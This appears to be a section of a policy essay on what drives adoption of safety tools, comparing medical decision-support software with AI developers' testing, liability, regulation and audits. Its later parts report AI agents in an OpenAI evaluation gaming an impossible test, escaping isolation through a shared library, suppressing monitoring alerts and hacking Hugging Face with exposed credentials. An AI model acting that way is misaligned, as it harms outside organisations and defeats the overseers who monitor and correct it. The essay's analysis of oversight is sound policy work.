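Testing can help the company in court. A person suing for negligence must show that the company failed to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. Records of thorough evaluations, and of what staff did about the results, are good evidence that the company took care. Custom matters here too. Several leading companies now test for dangerous abilities before release, so a rival that skipped these tests would struggle to argue that no reasonable company runs them.

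Plaintiffs can use the same records against a company that found a danger and did nothing. In 1981 a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford, on top of compensation, over a Pinto that caught fire when another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness in the fuel system, but its managers had gone ahead without making inexpensive fixes. Without those tests, Ford could have argued more plausibly that it did not know about the danger.

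Testing therefore reduces both the chance of harm and the chance of losing a lawsuit for an AI developer that is willing to delay or retrain a model after a bad result. A developer that expects to release the model anyway has a legal reason to test less or to describe the results vaguely.

Doctors face a milder version of this problem because a doctor's record of a rejected warning concerns one patient, while a developer's test result may concern every user of a model and possibly many other people.

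### Privilege, disclosure and insurance

In the United States, legal privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court if their purpose was to get legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, so a company can't hide a log of its model's actions by sending a copy to a lawyer.

Privilege may encourage staff to investigate more frankly, but it can also keep the findings from people who need them, because sharing a report widely can end its protection. This has already happened with data breaches. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people who work on breach investigations and found that lawyers often discouraged written reports and recommendations. An AI developer that handled its incidents this way might protect itself in court, but its engineers might repeat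 a mistake because they never saw the findings.

Duties to disclose incidents and protections for whistleblowers make it harder to hide a known danger, and California law has versions of both for the largest developers. If a company must report an incident, hiding it becomes a separate violation. Keeping a danger out of the written record is also less useful to a company when employees can safely report that their managers ignored it. But these rules take effect only after somebody has noticed a problem, and a duty to report could make a company less eager to look for one.

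Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public learned of the hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies chose to disclose them. This claim is too strong for OpenAI, since Hugging Face had detected the break-in on its own. It fits Anthropic's incidents better, because the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

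Insurance could reward testing, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to charge less to companies with good monitors, or to refuse to cover companies without them. But Freedman and Hadfield say that insurers have no trusted outside assessments for judging catastrophic AI risks. Freedman has an interest in this argument because he runs an organisation that promotes such assessments, but insurers clearly can't set sensible prices from a company's blog posts.

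Some insurers would rather not cover AI risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to decide on insurers' requests for exclusions and to require leading AI companies that sell to the state to have explicit cover. An exclusion would give a company a reason to be careful, because it would have to pay for its own accidents, but it would also remove an outside party that might have insisted on tests. The paper also recommends "safe harbors", legal protection for people who test or audit AI systems in good faith, provided that they follow good practice and that victims can still hold someone responsible.

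### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over its models' July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. His office had announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September. Eight other states had sued OpenAI in October, but *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes those cases as being about harm to people who used ChatGPT. California's case is mostly about what OpenAI did while training and testing models internally.

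In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. He alleges that the company deliberately leaves out or removes some of the protections in its public products when it trains and experiments with models. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped from the test environment.

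The state claims that OpenAI violated California's law against unfair competition, partly by misleading the public about how strictly it controlled its tests. It also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged conduct.

Bonta also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI recently told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted every person whom OpenAI allegedly misled. A court order to change its practices may well matter more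 to OpenAI than the penalties.

The case shows how a company's safety records can be used against it. Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The figure of 80 also came from OpenAI, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests the company ran and how closely it checked them. A developer that checked fewer records would probably report a lower number.

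But Bonta also blames OpenAI for gaps in its monitoring, so less monitoring would have been a poor defence. The allegation about missed signs resembles OpenAI's own account of the late-May warning that stalled inside the company. If the state can prove its allegations, OpenAI's best protection would have been to monitor the tests and act on what staff found. OpenAI's public assurances may also work against it, as the pharmacy's advertising did in Michigan.

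OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. A spokesperson said that since the attack the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, but Bonta alleges that it answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

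Other companies face similar claims, though not from the state. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which the fund and three other non-profits prepared four days earlier, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. One of its examples is the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic had disclosed itself. OpenAI may still be liable even if the whole industry has the same problem, because a court can find an industry's usual practice inadequate. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports testimony to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. A judge might accept that practice as reasonable care or decide that the whole industry should do better.

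OpenAI extended its monitoring in August, three months before Bonta filed the suit, so the suit can't have been the reason, though the company may already have expected legal trouble. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November. By early December there was no public sign of a ruling or a formal answer from OpenAI, and the state's claims remained unproven.

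## Payment, legal requirements and accidents

Some programs failed, but the same busy doctors came to use other medical tools routinely under the same malpractice laws. Electrocardiogram machines suggest a diagnosis, British general practices calculate patients' heart risk by computer, and within ten years of its approval a detection program was checking most mammograms of older American women. These tools saved their users time, earned them a fee or helped them meet a requirement, though there was often no evidence that patients did better.

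### Electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a set of curves. In the late 1950s, researchers began writing programs to interpret these curves, and manufacturers later built the programs into the recording machines. A nurse records the ECG as usual, and the printout includes a suggested diagnosis without anyone having to type in findings.

The programs spread although they were less accurate than specialists. *The Diagnostic Performance of Computer Programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* (Willems et al., 1991) compared nine programs with eight cardiologists on 1,220 cases in which other evidence had established the diagnosis. The median program was right in 69.7% of cases and the median cardiologist in 76.3%. But checking a draft is faster for a doctor than writing a report from scratch. In a 1997 experiment by David Brailer and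 colleagues, the computer's draft cut cardiologists' reading time by 28% and brought their readings closer to those of experts.

No law required hospitals to buy the ECG program or doctors to use it. Hospitals bought it as part of a machine they needed anyway. American doctors could charge the same fee for interpreting an ECG whether or not a computer had drafted the report, so they benefited from the time it saved.

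The drafts can also harm patients. Frank Bogun and colleagues (2004) reviewed 2,298 ECGs that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and found that 19% of the labels were wrong. The errors affected 382 patients. The doctor failed to correct the mistake for 92 of them, and some received drugs they didn't need.

### QRISK

QRISK estimates a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years from facts such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. Julia Hippisley-Cox and colleagues developed it from the records of British general practices and published it in 2007. Its success is evidence against the idea that doctors reject programs because they dislike probabilities.

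The practice's computer already holds most of the facts and can work out the score. From 2009 the National Health Service paid practices to assess the risk of patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure, and it began offering people aged 40 to 74 regular health checks that include a risk score. English local authorities have been legally required to offer these checks since 2013. In 2014 national guidelines recommended QRISK2, an updated version, for deciding which patients to offer cholesterol-lowering drugs called statins.

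Payment and guidelines made QRISK2 common, but Samuel Finnikin and colleagues (2017) found that most patients who started a statin had no QRISK2 score on record.

The benefit to patients seems small. *Risk Scoring for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease*, a 2017 review of heart-risk scores in general by Kunal Karmali and colleagues, included three trials that counted heart attacks, strokes and similar events. In those trials, 5.4% of patients had one when doctors used a score and 5.3% when they didn't. Kiara Chang and colleagues (2016) estimated that attending an English health check lowered a person's ten-year risk by 0.21 percentage points. At that rate, about 480 people would have to attend to prevent one event in ten years, and the score is only one part of the check.

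### Computer-aided mammography

Mammography offers the best test of whether adoption brings benefit, because American clinics widely adopted computer-aided detection and researchers then measured the results. These programs mark suspicious spots on a breast X-ray for the radiologist to review after her own reading. US regulators approved the first one in 1998, and a few years later Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began to pay extra for their use. *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* (Joshua Fenton and colleagues, 2013) reports that the share of Medicare patients' mammograms read with such a program rose from 3.6% in 2001 to 60.5% in 2006.

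An earlier study by Fenton and colleagues, *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (2007), covered 429,345 mammograms at 43 American clinics, seven of which introduced the program. At those seven clinics, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which means about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by almost a fifth, but radiologists found cancers at nearly the same rate, 4.15 per 1,000 mammograms before and 4.20 after.

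Constance Lehman and colleagues (2015) largely answered the possible objection that these clinics were still learning to use early software on film. Their paper, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, covers digital mammograms taken from 2003 to 2009.

| | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Cancers that radiologists caught | 85.3% | 87.3% |
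| Healthy women they correctly cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 4.1 | 4.1 |

On average, the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the program caught a smaller share of cancers when using it. Perhaps some of them looked less carefully when it marked nothing. Neither study randomly assigned clinics to use the program, but a large benefit would probably have shown up in more than 600,000 mammograms. By then Americans were paying an estimated $400 million a year for the program.

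In England, two people normally read each mammogram, so a program could replace one of them. Fiona Gilbert and colleagues (2008) tested this on 31,057 women. One reader with the program caught 87.2% of the cancers and two readers caught 87.7%, but the single reader called back slightly more healthy women. A later cost analysis found that the equipment and extra callbacks would probably cost more than the saved reading time was worth. The health service, which would have borne those costs itself, did not adopt the program widely.

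Newer AI did better in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, where Kristina Lång's team used it to decide which mammograms needed two readers and to mark suspicious areas. Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under ordinary double reading. Slightly fewer cancers appeared between screenings (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76), although this difference could be due to chance. American clinics had paid for the older programs for years before anyone had evidence this good.

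### Tools built on language models

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note the doctor would otherwise write. Aaron Tierney and colleagues (2025) reported that 7,260 physicians in one large Californian medical group used a scribe in about 2.6 million visits over 63 weeks. They estimated that the scribes saved 15,791 hours of writing, or about 22 seconds per visit. In a randomised trial with 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, Paul Lukac and colleagues (2025) found that one scribe cut the time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with usual practice, while another had no clear effect.

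These savings are small relative to the enthusiasm for scribes. Doctors may value the reduced effort more than the time saved, and their employers, who usually pay for the scribes, may hope for more complete billing records or fewer resignations.

OpenEvidence, a reference tool, answers medical questions with citations. It is free for American clinicians because advertisers pay for it. In July 2025 the company said that more than 40% of American physicians used it daily. The doctor has to open it herself, as she would have with MYCIN, but she types one question of her own instead of answering 50. Doctors will evidently seek out advice if it is quick and answers a question they already have. The early studies of both kinds of tool mostly measured time, satisfaction and the quality of the text, so they can't show whether patients became healthier.

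### Who bears the cost and who gains

| Tool | Who paid | Who saved time | Who required it | Benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG reading | Hospitals, as part of the machine | The doctor reading the ECG | Nobody | Plausible, with some harm from errors |
| QRISK | The health service | Practices, because the record supplied the data | Guidelines; local authorities must offer the checks | Small or none |
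| Older mammography programs | Medicare and other American insurers | Nobody in the US | Nobody | None visible |
| AI scribes | Mostly employers | The doctor, a little | Nobody | Unknown |
| OpenEvidence | Advertisers | The doctor, when she has a question | Nobody | Unknown |

These cases suggest a simple rule. A person or organisation will adopt a tool if

own gain + payment for using it + expected penalty for not using it > own cost

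A tool's benefit to patients influences a doctor's decision to use it only through the doctor's conscience, concern for reputation or fear of a lawsuit. Doctors can therefore reject a tool that helps patients or adopt one that doesn't.

Suppose the Leeds program took a doctor five minutes per patient and prevented one death for every 360 patients, the most favourable reading of the eight-hospital trial. A hospital would then save a life for only 30 hours of doctors' time, but each junior doctor would spend five minutes per patient and almost never see a benefit. In the opposite case, the American mammography program brought patients no measurable benefit but earned the clinic a fee.

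A rule like this is easy to fit to a handful of successes after the fact. The timing of the mammography program's spread and the contrast with England are better evidence. Use of the program rose sharply once Medicare paid for it, though marketing and the switch from film to digital images probably helped too.

An AI developer pays for its safety tools and gains when they protect its products or its own computers. Filters on public products fit the rule well, since a scandal over ChatGPT would hurt OpenAI. The rule predicts that developers will do less about dangers that fall mainly on outsiders, such as an experimental model that attacks another company. Hardly anyone pays a developer to run an evaluation. Governments could change this by buying AI only from companies that accept outside audits, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. For now, outside pressure comes mainly from legal requirements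 and public promises.

### What the EU, California and the White House require

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its strictest duties to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

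| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Duties under the Act from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed 29 September 2026, first deadlines 31 December 2026 |
| Main duties | Write a safety framework, evaluate models and report on each to the EU's AI Office before release | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |
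| Outside checks | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | None, but companies must describe any they use | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | None among the four main commitments |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | None |

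California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, at most 0.2% of revenue for any company above the $500 million limit. A company with annual revenue of $26 billion takes in $1 billion every two weeks. If a two-week delay reduced that by only 1%, the company would lose $10 million, ten times the maximum penalty. The fine alone gives such a company little reason to delay a model, although publicity or several violations could give it more. A European fine for the same company could reach $780 million.

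The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the EU's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the July breach, which OpenAI used only internally. SB 53 does cover risks from internal use, but its definition of an incident mostly concerns death, injury or a greatly increased risk of catastrophe, so a break-in that hurts nobody might not qualify.

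The White House accord carries no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to its four layers of checks, and that President Trump called it morally binding. The internal controls should cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that access computer systems in unintended ways. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes the pressure at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had hacked other companies, and 73% of people in a September poll worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

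The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December, after a meeting with the companies. Each company should form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Minimum standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

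A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with auditors, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has an interest in the answer, but Brundage and colleagues had raised the same problem in January. They want an official body that can revoke bad auditors' accreditation, and rules to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Freedman and Hadfield support a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, that would license independent organisations to check developers' safety frameworks.

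### How companies kept earlier promises

The accord resembles an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments, which sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. These included testing their models, protecting the models' weights and reporting on safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. A company scored a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had kept its promise.

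The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. Companies that had signed earlier tended to do better, as did members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 companies at zero. These scores probably reflect what companies disclose more than how well they guard their weights, since describing defences helps attackers. Some of the signatories also mostly don't develop their own models. The low scores are therefore probably not a counterexample to the rule about costs and gains, which implies that companies will guard models that were expensive to train.

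Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without publishing any proof. Their study also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. The commitments included no way to check compliance, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future ones specify what evidence would count and require a public report after a set period, such as six months. The 2026 accord is an improvement because it has dates and auditors, but it doesn't commit the companies to publish what the auditors find. Since 2023, several developers have also weakened their own pledges to pause, so a signature is only moderate evidence of what a company will do when a promise becomes hard to keep.

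### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, an accident changed OpenAI's practices faster than any of these rules had. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and had made the models less likely to refuse such work so that it could measure their full ability.

One warning came in late May, when staff noticed that models were getting out to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a cybersecurity monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The Next Web reports that the alert was traced to agents using an improvised message board and did not stop the evaluation. Because this warning came from software rather than staff, it is closer to a drug alert that a doctor overrides.

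On 8 July OpenAI started a new round of tests with tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Some agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for each other through a shared software library, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days.

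The agents targeted Hugging Face as a possible source of clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. OpenAI acknowledged this later that month when it disclosed its models' role.

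OpenAI immediately paused research-cluster work in which advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case what could restart. On 18 August, five weeks after the attack, it announced much wider monitoring and stricter isolation, and disclosed its two-week pause in training. Safety research was among the first work to move to the more secure systems. In its technical report, OpenAI also promises a central process for responding to incidents, which might keep the next warning from being held up.

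The immediate halt to research work was clearly a response to the break-in, but the later changes probably also stemmed from OpenAI's own policy. That policy called for a pause if a model reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, as Astra might have done. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI told journalists its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had made them more urgent.

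OpenAI paused training again in September and then held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

In terms of the rule, the accident raised what OpenAI expected to lose by not monitoring. The models had compromised part of its own research systems as well as another company's, so the danger was now real and affected OpenAI directly. The change also depended on disclosure, because OpenAI would have been under much less pressure to act if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

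### Whether medicine had a similar accident

The closest medical case is the death of Betsy Lehman, a health columnist at the *Boston Globe*. In late 1994 the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston gave her about four times the intended dose of a chemotherapy drug. Staff discovered the error about two months later, when they reviewed research records. The accident led the institute to adopt, among other changes, computerised chemotherapy ordering with dose limits, a form of decision support that directly addressed the error.

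Federal money, more than publicity about medical errors, seems to have led most American hospitals to order drugs by computer. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated in *To Err Is Human* that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 hospital patients a year, and large employers began pressing hospitals to adopt computerized drug ordering. A decade later, Ashish Jha and colleagues (2009) found that only 17% of American hospitals had fully introduced it. That year Congress offered hospitals and doctors roughly $30 billion to use electronic records, with later penalties for those that didn't. By 2015, 96% of general hospitals had a certified records system, and using it for drug orders was one of the conditions for payment.

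No accident like the Lehman case prompted hospitals to adopt diagnostic programs. A missed diagnosis usually harms one patient, often slowly, and it is rarely obvious that a program would have caught it. Accidents at AI developers can be much more visible because a single one may involve hundreds of agents and another company's security team. But after an accident, people learn about the failure that has just happened. Dana-Farber's dose limits would not have caught a wrong diagnosis, and a monitor trained on July's break-in may miss a different kind of attack.

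### When a requirement becomes paperwork

When a tool is required by law, people may report using it without getting the benefit. In 2010 Ontario made hospitals report publicly on their use of a surgical safety checklist. In an earlier international study, the death rate had fallen from 1.5% to 0.8% after hospitals introduced the checklist. Ontario's hospitals soon reported using it in nearly all operations. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared results at 101 hospitals. The death rate was 0.71% before the checklist was introduced and 0.65% after, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications hardly changed. Some teams may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was supposed to prompt, although hospitals that were already fairly safe also had less to gain.

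A 2014 US law required doctors to consult an approved decision-support program before ordering an expensive scan, such as an MRI, for a Medicare patient. If the ordering doctor skipped the program, the penalty would have fallen on the wrong party, because Medicare would have refused to pay whoever performed the scan. Such software was also often of little help. In an earlier trial, Peter Hussey and colleagues (2015) found that it could not match about two-thirds of orders to any guideline. Medicare repeatedly postponed the penalties and dropped its rules in 2024 without ever enforcing them.

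Outside audits of AI developers could also become a "checkbox exercise", as Brundage and colleagues warn. They distinguish four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody yet knows how to do such an audit. They also argue that an audit should expire when the model or its safeguards change, which can happen within weeks. The accord doesn't specify a level of assurance or an expiry date.

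The investigation of the July attack shows what a more useful review might require. OpenAI gave the three researchers more than a thousand complete transcripts, and they took no payment. But they spent only six days at OpenAI's premises, the company could remove confidential information from their report, and its plans for fixing the problem were outside their scope. An auditor with less access could satisfy the accord and still miss a test that nobody was monitoring.
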